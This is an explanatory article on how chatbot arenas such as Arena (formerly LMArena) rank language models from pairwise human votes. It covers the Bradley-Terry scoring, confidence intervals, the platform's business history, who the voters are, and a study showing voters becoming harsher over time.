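# Human pairwise evaluation of chatbots and the influence of raters' backgrounds

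## What is a chatbot arena, and how does a comparison work?

A chatbot arena is a website that ranks chatbots by combining many visitors' votes on their answers. A visitor types a question, two anonymous chatbots reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The best-known arena is Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and which was later called LMArena. Because the votes express preferences, the ranking may depend on who votes. People who differ in politics, country or education can disagree about which of the same two answers is better, sometimes without either person being wrong.

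Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs trained on a very large body of text to produce text of their own. People ask chatbots for things that have many good answers, such as a cover letter or an explanation of inflation, so the replies cannot be graded against a fixed answer key.

### Why people grade the answers

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, ask multiple-choice questions or set problems with one short solution, and a computer checks the results against an answer key. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what such tests can miss. Two models answered a multiple-choice question about what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds. One model, LLaMA-13B, had learned only to continue text. The other, Vicuna-13B,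 was the same model after further training on conversations. Both answered that the money supply increases, so an answer key would have given them the same mark. When asked to explain how this affects daily life, with three examples, LLaMA-13B repeated phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna-13B explained the effects on interest rates, prices and jobs.

Software that grades a reply by how closely it resembles a reference answer can misjudge it, since a good reply may use entirely different words. Fixed tests have another weakness: their questions can end up in the text that models learn from, so a high score may reflect memory. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave this as a reason for building the platform they describe in *Chatbot Arena*. They sorted benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and by whether the grade comes from a correct answer or from human preference.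 Their arena combines fresh questions with human preference.

### One battle from start to finish

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. Suppose a visitor wants to know whether rent control would help tenants in their city. They type the question into a text box, and the site picks two models, sends the question to both and shows the replies side by side without naming the models. Reply A might be a short warning that rent caps discourage building, and reply B a long explanation of how caps protect people from losing their homes.

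A visitor who cannot decide may ask a follow-up question, and both models answer again. The same two models stay in the conversation until the visitor votes, according to Arena's guide *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (last updated in November 2026). Conversations are usually short, averaging 1.3 turns in the data that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024. A turn is one user message and the replies to it.

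The visitor then votes for A or B. Chiang and colleagues also provided two buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", for people who are unsure. The site reveals which models wrote the replies only after the vote. If the visitor keeps typing in the same chat, the site draws a new pair of models for the next reply.

The comparison leaves a record of the conversation, the two models and the vote, but not the reason for the vote. If the visitor in the example chose B, it may have been because B was longer, because it had its facts right or because the visitor already favoured rent control.

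Visitors can also chat with one model of their choice or compare two models they pick by name. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes between named models do not affect the official ranking, and neither do votes cast after a visitor learns the names in a battle.

Visitors do not choose which models they compare in a battle, and some of the models are not yet publicly available. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires every battle to include at least one public model and at least a fifth of battles to be between two public models. Arena may select new and leading models more often than others, and it reweights the votes when it computes the scores to correct for this uneven selection.

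### The reasons for the design

Arena asks visitors to compare two replies instead of marking each out of ten because Chiang and colleagues saw no practical way to make a large crowd of strangers apply the same scale. Two people might give the same reply a seven and a nine, but both can say which of two replies they prefer. Comparisons lose some information. A narrow win counts the same as a large one, and a win over a poor reply counts the same as a win over an excellent one, although the "both are bad" button recovers a little of this information. Zheng and colleagues pointed out another practical problem when discussing automatic graders: the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs. Arena therefore uses a statistical model that can rank two chatbots even if they have rarely been compared directly.

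The arena hides the chatbots' names so that visitors judge the replies rather than the reputations of the companies behind them. But a chatbot can still reveal its identity, for instance when a visitor asks who made it. Chiang and colleagues therefore searched the conversations for the names of models and companies, such as "Claude" or "OpenAI", and removed any conversation that contained one. An experienced visitor could still recognise a model by its style, so the blinding is good but probably not perfect.

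Visitors choose their own prompts (the messages that they send to the models) partly because the founders wanted variety and partly because a free chatbot with no restrictions on topic gives people a reason to come. It also means that developers cannot know the exact questions in advance. The price is that two visitors rarely judge the same pair of replies. If one group of visitors turns out to favour a certain model, the group may have different tastes from everyone else, or it may just ask about different things. Votes alone often cannot tell these explanations apart, which matters a great deal for any study of raters' backgrounds. (A rater is anyone who judges answers, whether as a volunteer or for pay.)

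Arena gives voters no common grading instructions. Its *How It Works* asks visitors only to decide which answer best fits their needs. This follows from the same problem that ruled out marks out of ten, but the company also defends it on principle. When LMArena reintroduced itself to new users in June 2025, it described human preferences as "subjective, diverse, and complex" and gave this as the reason everyone should be able to contribute. Voters can therefore reward accuracy, brevity, a friendly tone or agreement with their own opinions, and they don't have to check any facts before voting.

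### From student project to company

The platform grew quickly, with the largest jump coming after it became a business. It collected around 30,000 votes in its first month, according to Zheng and colleagues. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. In April 2025, Arena announced that it had passed 3 million votes, evaluated more than 400 public models, and run over 300 tests of models before their release.

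That same month the project became a company, founded by Wei-Lin Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos, who had worked on it as graduate students, and the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica. In its announcement, Arena said it had not fully worked out its business model but expected AI companies to want neutral and reliable evaluations. Investors put in $100 million the following month.

In September 2025, LMArena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives businesses and AI developers an analysis of how models perform with the site's users. Some of the companies whose models appear in the ranking are therefore also customers of the company that publishes it. This does not show that payment changes a model's rank, and the company's policy offers some protection. The company says that it cannot pause or stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and that it will publish the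 score. The policy is looser for unreleased models, which a developer may withdraw.

In January 2026 the company raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and shortened its name to Arena. LMArena's funding announcement, *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, reported 50 million votes since the previous May. Angelopoulos told users in *$100M in eight months* that the total had passed 82 million by the end of June, with more than 700 million conversations and over 10 million visitors a month.

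The 50 million votes covered images, video, web design and search as well as text, so the ranking of text chatbots rests on fewer than 50 million. The June numbers work out to roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because visitors who chat with a single model have nothing to vote on, and partly because voting is optional.

Angelopoulos also reported annualized revenue of $100 million, which is what Arena would earn in a year if its recent income continued. It may not continue, because customers pay according to how much they use the service. Angelopoulos acknowledged that the income is not recurring in the way a subscription is, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that Arena raised a further $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation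 of $3.1 billion, in a round led jointly by the venture capital firms Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures.

### Who uses the rankings

AI developers use Arena both to advertise their models and to improve them. A high position on its leaderboard (the published ranking) is good publicity, and Chiang and colleagues already described the leaderboard as widely cited by leading developers. Before releasing a model, a developer can enter an unfinished version in battles under a codename, as Google did with an image generator that visitors knew as "Nano Banana". Under Arena's policy, the test runs until the rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes, unless the developer withdraws the model first. The developer then receives the results privately, and Arena also shares conversation data to help with improvements. Developers may test several versions of a model before making one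 public, so the tastes of Arena's voters can influence which version everybody else gets.

Businesses that buy AI services have to choose between many similar products, and HedgeCo.Net attributed part of investors' interest in Arena to the resulting demand for independent evaluation. Journalists use the ranking as a scoreboard. When Sherwood News covered the January funding round, it sent readers who wanted to know "who's up and who's down" in AI to the leaderboard.

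Researchers also use the votes to check whether a language model can replace the voters. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers now ask one language model to grade the answers of others, but they need some evidence that its choices resemble those of people. Zheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in this role, using about 3,000 votes from the arena and about 3,000 from experts. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

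This result was encouraging, but the same experiments showed why the check was necessary. When the researchers gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and its inconsistent verdicts usually favoured whichever answer came first. Agreement with arena voters also shows only that a grader's verdicts match the preferences of those particular people. If the voters are unusual in some way, the grader may well be unusual in the same way, and it can carry their preferences into tests in which no human votes.

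### Volunteer arenas and panel studies

Arena's voters are volunteers who ask what they like, vote when they feel like it, and get free access to good chatbots in return. This lets the platform collect tens of millions of votes, which would be extremely expensive to buy. However, voters don't have to state their age, politics or education during a battle. A researcher who has only the conversations and votes can see a prompt's language and subject, but can only guess what kind of person wrote it.

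In a panel study, by contrast, the researchers recruit the raters, usually pay them, and record their backgrounds. They can aim for a group that resembles a country's population, or recruit enough people from a small minority to draw conclusions about it. They can also show everyone the same answers, so that differences between groups reflect their tastes rather than the questions they asked. All this costs money, so panels are much smaller than arenas. Paid raters may also care less about the answers than people who asked the questions themselves.

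Some research falls between the two. For the expert votes in their test of GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues wrote a fixed set of 80 questions covering eight areas, such as writing, mathematics and the humanities. They controlled both the questions and who judged the answers. To find out whether conservatives and progressives, or Germans and Indians, would rank the same chatbots differently, researchers also need to know each rater's group.

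## How are votes turned into a ranking?

Arena gives every chatbot a single score and chooses the scores that best predict the votes. The difference between two chatbots' scores gives an expected win rate, the share of their battles that one of them is expected to win. The calculation uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments in which people compare things two at a time. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the model's theory for cases where the numbers of competitors and comparisons both become very large, as in an arena with hundreds of chatbots and millions of votes.

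### From votes to win rates

Arena excludes some votes from the calculation. When many visitors send the same prompt, it keeps only a limited number of those votes, which removes about 10% of the total, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Since September 2025 it has also dropped the votes of users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous. Chiang and colleagues had earlier tested a filter of this kind, which compares each user's votes with previous votes on the same pairs of chatbots. At its stricter setting, it caught 13 of 25 users who had typed nonsense or kept repeating themselves, and wrongly flagged 1 of 25 ordinary users. Such a filter could also remove some real disagreement, because a person with consistent but unusual tastes would differ from previous voters too.

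The remaining votes go into a table with a row and a column for every chatbot, where each cell holds the win rate of the row's chatbot against the column's. Ranking the chatbots by their row averages would be misleading, because a chatbot compared mostly with weak opponents would look better than it is. The table also has too many cells for the votes to fill. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22 covers 427 chatbots, which form 90,951 possible pairs. Its 9,241,799 votes average only about a hundred per pair, and many pairs were never compared because one chatbot was removed before the other was added.

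In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues began counting a tie as half a win and half a loss for each chatbot. Suppose chatbot A has 100 battles against chatbot B, of which it wins 52, loses 32 and ties 16. The ties add 8 wins to A's 52, so its win rate is 60%. If ties were left out, it would be 62% (52 of 84).

The current leaderboard evidently still counts ties, because Arena offers a separate version without them. For the leading chatbots, this version contains about a quarter fewer votes. Its scores are also further apart, since counting a tie as half a win pulls every win rate towards 50%. The gap between the first and the hundredth chatbot is 113 points without ties and 87 with them.

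It is less clear how Arena scores "both are bad" today, since the 2023 rule mentions only ties. If Arena counts "both are bad" as a tie, two terrible replies affect the scores in the same way as two excellent ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of Arena votes, instead codes a tie as 0.5 and "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry model gives each chatbot one number, its strength. If chatbot A has strength *a* and chatbot B has strength *b*, the probability that a voter prefers A is

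P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is the constant 2.718. Two equally strong chatbots each win half the time. A chatbot that is stronger by 1 wins 73% of battles, and one that is stronger by 2 wins 88%. Only the differences matter, so adding 5 to every strength would leave all the predictions unchanged.

The formula also predicts the results of battles that have never taken place. Suppose A beats B at odds of three to two, and B beats C at the same odds. The odds multiply, so A should beat C at odds of nine to four, or about 69% of the time.

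Arena estimates the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. The software starts with a guess at the strengths and uses it to calculate the probability of each vote. Each vote adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. If A's predicted chance of beating B is 90%, a vote for A adds 0.11 and a vote for B adds 2.30. The software adjusts the strengths until the total penalty is as small as possible. At that point, each chatbot's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

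### An example with three chatbots

In this invented example, every pair has met 100 times, and the counts already include half-wins for ties.

| Pair | Votes | Observed win rate of the first | Win rate after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 to 40 | 60% | 60.3% |
| B against C | 60 to 40 | 60% | 60.3% |
| A against C | 70 to 30 | 70% | 69.7% |

The first two rows alone would imply that A beats C about 69 times in 100, but it won 70. No set of three strengths reproduces all three results exactly. The best fit is 0.417 for A, 0 for B and −0.417 for C. With these strengths, A's expected wins are 60.3 against B and 69.7 against C, a total of 130, which is the number it actually won.

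Strengths like 0.417 are awkward to read, so Arena converts them to the Elo scale used to rank chess players. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The conversion multiplies each strength by 173.7 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adds a constant. The platform's early code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces, used 1,000. This gives A 1,072 points, B 1,000 and C 928.

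The constant is arbitrary, so a score means nothing on its own. In December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo led the board with 1,217 points, and the leader in November 2026 had 1,527. Subtracting one from the other does not measure three years of progress, because the two boards need not share a zero point. Within one board, however, any gap translates into an expected win rate:

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
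|---|---|
| 7 | 51% |
| 15 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

These win rates count a tie as half a win. Since some voters chose a tie, a 52% win rate means that fewer than 52% of voters picked the stronger chatbot.

### Why Arena stopped using running Elo updates

For its first months, Arena calculated its scores the way chess federations do, by updating two ratings after every game. The winner gains points and the loser loses the same number. That number depends on how surprising the result was and on a setting called K. If two chatbots both have 1,000 points and K is 32, the winner moves to 1,016 and the loser to 984. If the winner had been the clear favourite, it would have gained less.

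A larger K makes ratings adjust faster, which helps to place newcomers, but also makes them less stable. Whatever the value of K, recent games count for more than old ones. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, but a chatbot usually stays the same after its release, so the order of the votes should not matter. Chiang and colleagues at first worked around the problem by shuffling the votes into 1,000 orders and calculating the ratings for each. This made the scores stable but overestimated their uncertainty.

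In December 2023, Arena switched from Elo ratings to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. Chess federations need a rule that players around the world can apply after each game, but Arena has all its votes in one place. The new scores were very close to the old ones, and the estimates of uncertainty became more accurate. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, gives a more theoretical reason for the switch. Elo ratings updated vote by vote keep fluctuating however many votes arrive, while Bradley-Terry estimates converge if each chatbot has a true strength.

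The new method requires each chatbot to stay the same, but companies sometimes change theirs without notice. Chiang and colleagues therefore began to list dated versions separately. Surprisingly, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,201 and its June replacement only 1,152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win rate for the older version. Voters might really have preferred the older version, but the researchers also considered two other explanations: it had never faced the newest opponents, or Arena's visitors had changed over the summer. They brought the old version back and collected 1,000 new votes, and it still did well. The scores alone could not have ruled out a change in visitors, but this result counts against it as the explanation.

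### How close the leading chatbots are

On the leaderboard of November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder followed with 1,512 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,507. Under the rating formula, if 100 people each judged one battle between the top two, Carbon would be expected to win about 51 and Argon 49.

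Claude Opus 4.7 held tenth place with 1,501 points, only 26 behind the leader, Carbon, which should beat it about 54% of the time. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Arena recommends as a cheaper chatbot for daily use, trails Carbon by 46 points but should still win 43% of their battles. The gaps become substantial only much further down the ranking. Carbon should beat Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1,305 points, 78% of the time.

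A company can therefore advertise first place based on a difference that few individual users would notice. A small change in the votes can also reorder the leaders. For example, Carbon and Argon would swap places if a different set of voters moved the win rate between them by just over one percentage point.

### Confidence intervals and rank spreads

Some of these small differences may be due to chance, so Arena publishes a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, for each score. If Arena collected its votes again many times from the same kinds of visitors with the same kinds of questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of such votes would produce.

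Arena used to calculate the intervals by bootstrapping. It drew new sets of votes at random from the real ones, fitted the scores again for each set and measured how much the scores varied. In July 2025 it replaced this with a formula that gives almost the same answer with much less computing. It has since released the code that produces its leaderboards, so outsiders can repeat the calculation on the votes it has made public.

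More votes narrow an interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many. On a version of the text leaderboard with almost the same scores as the one above, Arena gave the leader 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, from 4,273 votes. The runner-up had 1,522, plus or minus 5, from 20,779 votes. The intervals overlap, so the order of the two is uncertain. Such a small gap is hard to confirm. If battles between the two were the only evidence, it would take nearly 10,000 of them to tell a true win rate of 51% from an even split.

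Arena gives each chatbot a unique rank based on its score, and this is the rank people usually quote. It also uses the intervals to give each chatbot a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank it could plausibly have. According to Arena, a chatbot's best rank is one plus the number of chatbots whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other chatbots whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own.

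The top chatbot's interval, for instance, runs from 1,516 to 1,536. No other chatbot's interval lies entirely above it, so its best rank is 1. Two other chatbots' intervals reach above 1,516, so its worst rank is 3. The second chatbot's rank also ranges from 1 to 3, and the third's from 1 to 8, so any of the three could plausibly be first. The ranges are much wider further down the ranking, and the chatbot in 50th place could be anywhere from 29th to 61st.

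Arena counts two chatbots as tied if their rank spreads overlap, even if their score intervals don't. For example, the second chatbot's rank spread is 1 to 3 and the fourth's is 3 to 10, so they count as tied, although four points separate their score intervals.

A 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty, so 427 separate intervals would be expected to miss about 21 chatbots' true scores. For the ranking, Chiang and colleagues therefore used wider intervals, designed to have a 95% probability of all containing the true scores at once, which meant that even fewer chatbots could be told apart.

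### Which chatbots meet, and how much each vote counts

For Arena, Chiang and colleagues designed an adaptive rule that picks each pair of chatbots with a probability proportional to how much another vote would narrow the interval around its win rate. One more vote on a pair with 100 battles reduces this uncertainty roughly a thousand times as much as one more vote on a pair with 10,000. Drawing pairs entirely at random would therefore waste votes on pairs that have already met many times.

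The researchers tested the adaptive sampling rule in a simulation. To estimate the table of win rates to a given precision, adaptive sampling needed 4,400 votes and random sampling needed 6,800, or 54% more. The benefit was much smaller for the scores that determine the ranking, where adaptive sampling needed 16,400 votes and random sampling 17,200. They generated the simulated votes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to real ones, so the test shows how the rule performs when the model's assumptions hold.

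Arena offsets this uneven selection by giving less weight to votes on common pairs. If one pair appears ten times as often as another, each of its votes counts a tenth as much. The scores then estimate what the results would be if every pair appeared equally often.

If the Bradley-Terry formula described voters perfectly, a chatbot's strength would be the same whichever opponents it met, and these weights would make no difference in the long run. In practice, a chatbot may do better against some opponents than its score predicts, so the mix of opponents matters. The weights also make the scores noisier. When Arena improved its weighting in July 2025, it warned that wider intervals would produce more ties. The weights balance only the pairs of chatbots, so any imbalance in the kinds of people who vote remains.

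Arena can also add terms to the formula for specific biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen chatbots, and it has counted the votes from these battles since May. Arena found that voters in them favoured the reply on the left and chatbots from the company whose chatbot had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term for each bias so that the fit could separate the effects of position and company from the chatbot's strength.

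Arena gives this flexibility as one reason for using the Bradley-Terry model, and it corrects for the length and formatting of replies in the same way. The method can correct only for factors that Arena records in every battle, which do not include a voter's politics or education.

### One strength for every voter and every prompt

The assumption that matters most for raters' backgrounds is that each chatbot has one strength, the same for every rater and prompt. Chiang and colleagues' own tests show that this assumption can be badly wrong across prompts. They compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an older model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations, which correspond to Elo leads of about 585 and 23 points. Thirty prompts give only a rough estimate,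 and an AI judge may differ from a human one, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

A single score combines both gaps into one number, which depends on how often people ask about programming and how often about films. This mix can change even if the chatbots don't. For example, the votes from converted one-to-one chats come with longer, harder prompts and more coding. Arena (2026) publishes separate rankings for some subjects, which helps. On software and IT questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over the runner-up was one point instead of seven, although a difference that small could be chance.

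The calculation returns scores even when the assumption fails. For example, chatbot A might beat B 60% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. Each would win half of its battles, so the fit would give all three the same score and wrongly predict an even split for every pair. One extra win for A would then put it in first place, even though most voters prefer C to A.

The same thing happens when raters differ. If some voters like long, cautious answers and others like short, blunt ones, each group has its own ranking, and the fit produces a compromise between them, even if their preferences are exactly opposite. Each group's weight depends on how many votes it casts, so someone who votes 200 times generally counts for far more than someone who votes once. An arena score is therefore an average over the people who voted and the questions they asked, and it may not match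 any individual voter's preferences.

Confidence intervals cannot reveal this problem. Chiang and colleagues chose intervals that remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong, but they are valid for the average that the formula would produce with unlimited votes from the same stream of visitors. If hardly any pensioners use the site, another million votes from its usual visitors will narrow the intervals without bringing the scores any closer to what pensioners prefer.

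## Who votes, and what do they ask?

People decide whether to visit Arena and, after reading two answers, whether to vote. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) point out in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* that Arena's data reflect both decisions. Either could bias the results. People who follow AI news are more likely to have heard of Arena, and people who care which answer is better are probably more likely to vote.

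In 2024, Chiang and colleagues predicted that their users would be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the newest models, and warned that this could bias the sample. At the time, the site usually received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, with spikes when the team added models or updated the leaderboard. This pattern fits their prediction, because such events mostly interest people who already follow AI.

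Arena now describes a broader community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users". In his message to users in June 2026, Angelopoulos compared taking part to democracy and called voting "the mechanism that allows us to represent people". However, Arena has no equivalent of the voter register that lets election officials work out who didn't vote, and its data contain no record of people who never visit.

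The audience has probably broadened as the site has grown, but growth alone doesn't show by how much. Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the data-labelling company Scale AI launched a competing arena. It says other platforms draw mostly tech enthusiasts, a contrast that benefits Scale.

### Languages and countries

In the founders' early data, which run to January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. The average user had cast fewer than three votes by then.

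English's share of votes soon fell. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed a log of votes that runs to August 2024. In the part they broke down by language, 57% of votes were in English, 11% in Chinese, 9% in Russian and 3% in German. These figures are not perfectly comparable with the earlier ones, because Chen and colleagues counted only battles between models whose versions never changed, but that probably doesn't explain a 20-point drop. LMArena (2025) reported a similar mix a year after the log ends, with prompts on its redesigned site in more than 100 languages and slightly more than half of them in English.

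Arena's voters who don't write in English still seem to be a different group from ChatGPT's non-English users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. In the Arena log, the most common languages other than English were Chinese and Russian, and Spanish had less than 2% of votes. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figures are for users, Arena's are for votes, and the periods differ.

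There is less information about voters' countries. According to the company's January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, the site had more than 5 million monthly users across 150 countries. The number of countries doesn't show how votes are divided among them, so one country could supply half the votes and a hundred could supply almost none.

The French government responded to the dominance of English by building its own arena, which it opened in October 2024 for a mostly French-speaking public. The arena had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (2026).

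### What voters ask about

Arena's prompts cover a very wide range of subjects. When Chiang and colleagues sorted the early ones by subject, they found 600 clusters, including poetry, coding, maths and medical questions, and the largest held only about 1% of the prompts. This variety doesn't show that the people asking are varied, because a few thousand programmers could produce a similar spread if they also asked about recipes, holidays and their health.

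In a 2024 presentation, Chiang and colleagues classed 19% of votes (280,000 of 1.5 million) as coding. By mid-2025, the share of coding prompts had grown, as had the share of "hard" prompts, which demand qualities such as specialist knowledge or problem-solving. About a third of prompts counted as hard, while the shares of maths and creative writing had shrunk.

Some shifts in these categories come from changes in labelling rather than changes in what voters ask. A language model assigns the labels, and when LMArena switched to a stricter model, requests with detailed instructions appeared much rarer. Simple questions remain common. In the log that Chen and colleagues used, about 44% of the votes on English prompts came from conversations with a single question that involved no code, maths, complex reasoning or problem-solving.

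What people ask depends partly on who they are. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, knows the professions of the people who use its chatbots. It classed 61% of medical professionals' questions about medicine and 51% of lawyers' questions about law as highly difficult. If more doctors joined Arena, the ranking could change both because doctors may judge answers differently and because they would bring harder medical questions, which some chatbots handle better than others.

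### What Arena records about its voters

Arena may know more about its visitors than it publishes. According to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), it may collect a visitor's age, date of birth, city, country, postal code and IP address, though it may hold these details for only some visitors.

Nothing in the policy suggests that Arena systematically records the other aspects of users' backgrounds. Arena does not intentionally collect sensitive personal information, and it asks European users not to submit their ethnicity, political opinions or religion. Education is not among the listed categories, although users could mention it in their profiles.

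The public data contain even less information about voters. LMSYS (2023), the research organisation that then ran the site, released 33,000 conversations with the vote, the time, the language and an anonymous number for each user. The log that Chen and colleagues used has a code for each voter but no conversation text. The July 2025 release has the text and a number linking votes from the same session, but the main fields LMArena described don't include a voter identifier. None of these descriptions includes a voter's age, country, education, ethnicity or politics.

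In April 2026 Arena released the full history of its leaderboards, which shows how the rankings changed but not who voted. Arena also lists research posts from November 2025 to November 2026 on subjects such as factual accuracy, coding agents and AI judges, but none of their titles or summaries concerns voters' backgrounds.

Without these records, outsiders cannot compare the voters with any population, calculate a separate ranking for each group or reweight the votes. If a critic claimed that a chatbot leads only because most voters are young programmers, nobody could test the claim with the public data, because that would take separate rankings for young programmers and for everyone else.

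Fradkin and colleagues used about 115,000 English-language battles from the 2024 and 2025 releases to estimate what voters value. Voters differed widely in how much weight they gave to accuracy and in their taste for features such as tables and long answers. But without records of voters' backgrounds, the researchers couldn't tell whether older people, conservatives or scientists cared most about accuracy.

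Arena's voters are very likely younger than the general population, since chatbot use is much more common among younger adults. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates that over half of people aged 25 to 34 used chatbots in February 2026, compared with about 8% of those aged 65 and over. Arena does not admit anyone under 18, but how its voters' ages compare with those of other chatbot users is otherwise unknown.

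Platforms can collect some of this information. Scale's arena, for example, offers separate rankings by region, profession and age group. Politics and ethnicity are more sensitive, particularly for a company that publishes some of its users' conversations. A conversation published with its writer's ethnicity and voting record could reveal who wrote it, even without a name.

### What a network address or a language can reveal

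Researchers who lack direct records can use the voter's network address and the language of the prompt instead. An address usually indicates the country and often the city, and it links votes made from the same connection at different times. However, the public log replaces each address with a scrambled code, so outsiders can see that two votes share an address but not where it is.

The log that Chen and colleagues studied contains 491,867 IP addresses, but the number of voters could be higher or lower. Everyone in a household or a university library may share one address, while a single voter may use one address at home and another on their phone.

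The most active 1% of IP addresses cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed. Some of these addresses may be networks shared by many people, but the figure suggests that a small group of regular voters has a large influence on the scores.

The language of a prompt is a rough guide to the rater's culture and a worse guide to their country. A Spanish prompt could come from Madrid, Mexico City or Miami. Many people whose first language is not English also write to chatbots in English, so an unknown number of the votes on English prompts come from Indians, Nigerians and Germans. Neither language nor network reliably indicates a rater's politics or education, because people with every opinion and level of schooling use the same languages and networks.

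### How voters became harder to please

Following the same addresses over time can still reveal something about the voters. Chen and colleagues did this to investigate the common complaint that chatbots get worse after release. Companies do sometimes change a model without renaming it, but people's expectations could also have risen. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers needed models that stayed the same and voters who did not know which ones they were judging.

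Chen and colleagues selected 1,260,967 blind Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on battles between fixed versions of models. These were either dated releases that their developers present as unchanging, or models that anyone can download. The votes covered 2,231 pairs of models. The researchers compared votes on each pair only with votes on the same pair at other times, so the arrival of better or worse models could not affect the result.

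For the same two models, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs of models had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare the two years. The share rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues calculated how often the stronger model won among decisive votes, those for one answer or the other. Its share showed no trend over seven months in 2024, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The 95% confidence interval for the total change in the stronger model's share ran from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.9.

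Relative judgements were less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell to as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, then steadied near the end of the year. Few people were voting then, and they were comparing a small set of early models. Because 92% of the study's votes date from 2024, the claim that relative judgements held steady rests mainly on that year.

### Could something else explain the change?

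Stricter voters are only one possible explanation for harsher verdicts on unchanged models. People might have asked harder questions, the models might have run on different settings, Arena might have redesigned its voting page, or the pool of voters might have changed. Chen and colleagues tested each of these alternatives by repeating the calculation on selected votes or with statistical adjustments.

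| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of prompts | 1.57 |
| Easy, single-question English conversations | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Within the periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same address over time | 1.90 |
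| Same address judging the same pair | 2.30 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Judging from the log, harder prompts appear to explain little of the rise. The log contains no text, so Chen and colleagues could not compare votes on identical questions. Instead, they calculated how much unrecorded differences between prompts would have to matter to explain away the trend. These would need to be 36 times as influential as the recorded differences under a standard assumption, and 2.7 times as influential under a more cautious one. The lower figure gives weaker support but is still a demanding requirement.

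A developer can also give an unchanged model new background instructions or a lower limit on length. Such changes would often alter how much the model writes, so the researchers repeated the test on models whose answers had stayed about the same length. The rise was smaller but still clear.

To check whether changes to the website explained the rise in "Both are bad" votes, the researchers searched the public history of its code and found 56 changes to the voting page. These votes kept rising between the changes, and they jumped no more at the eleven largest changes than around comparison dates when nothing major had changed.

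The composition of the voters matters most here, because if sceptics had replaced early enthusiasts, the average verdict would have become harsher even if no individual had changed. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 addresses that voted over at least a month and found that their verdicts became harsher too. Shared addresses weaken this test, because the people using them could have changed, for example when new students joined a university's network. But leaving out the most active 1% of addresses, which probably include the largest shared networks, barely changed the estimate.

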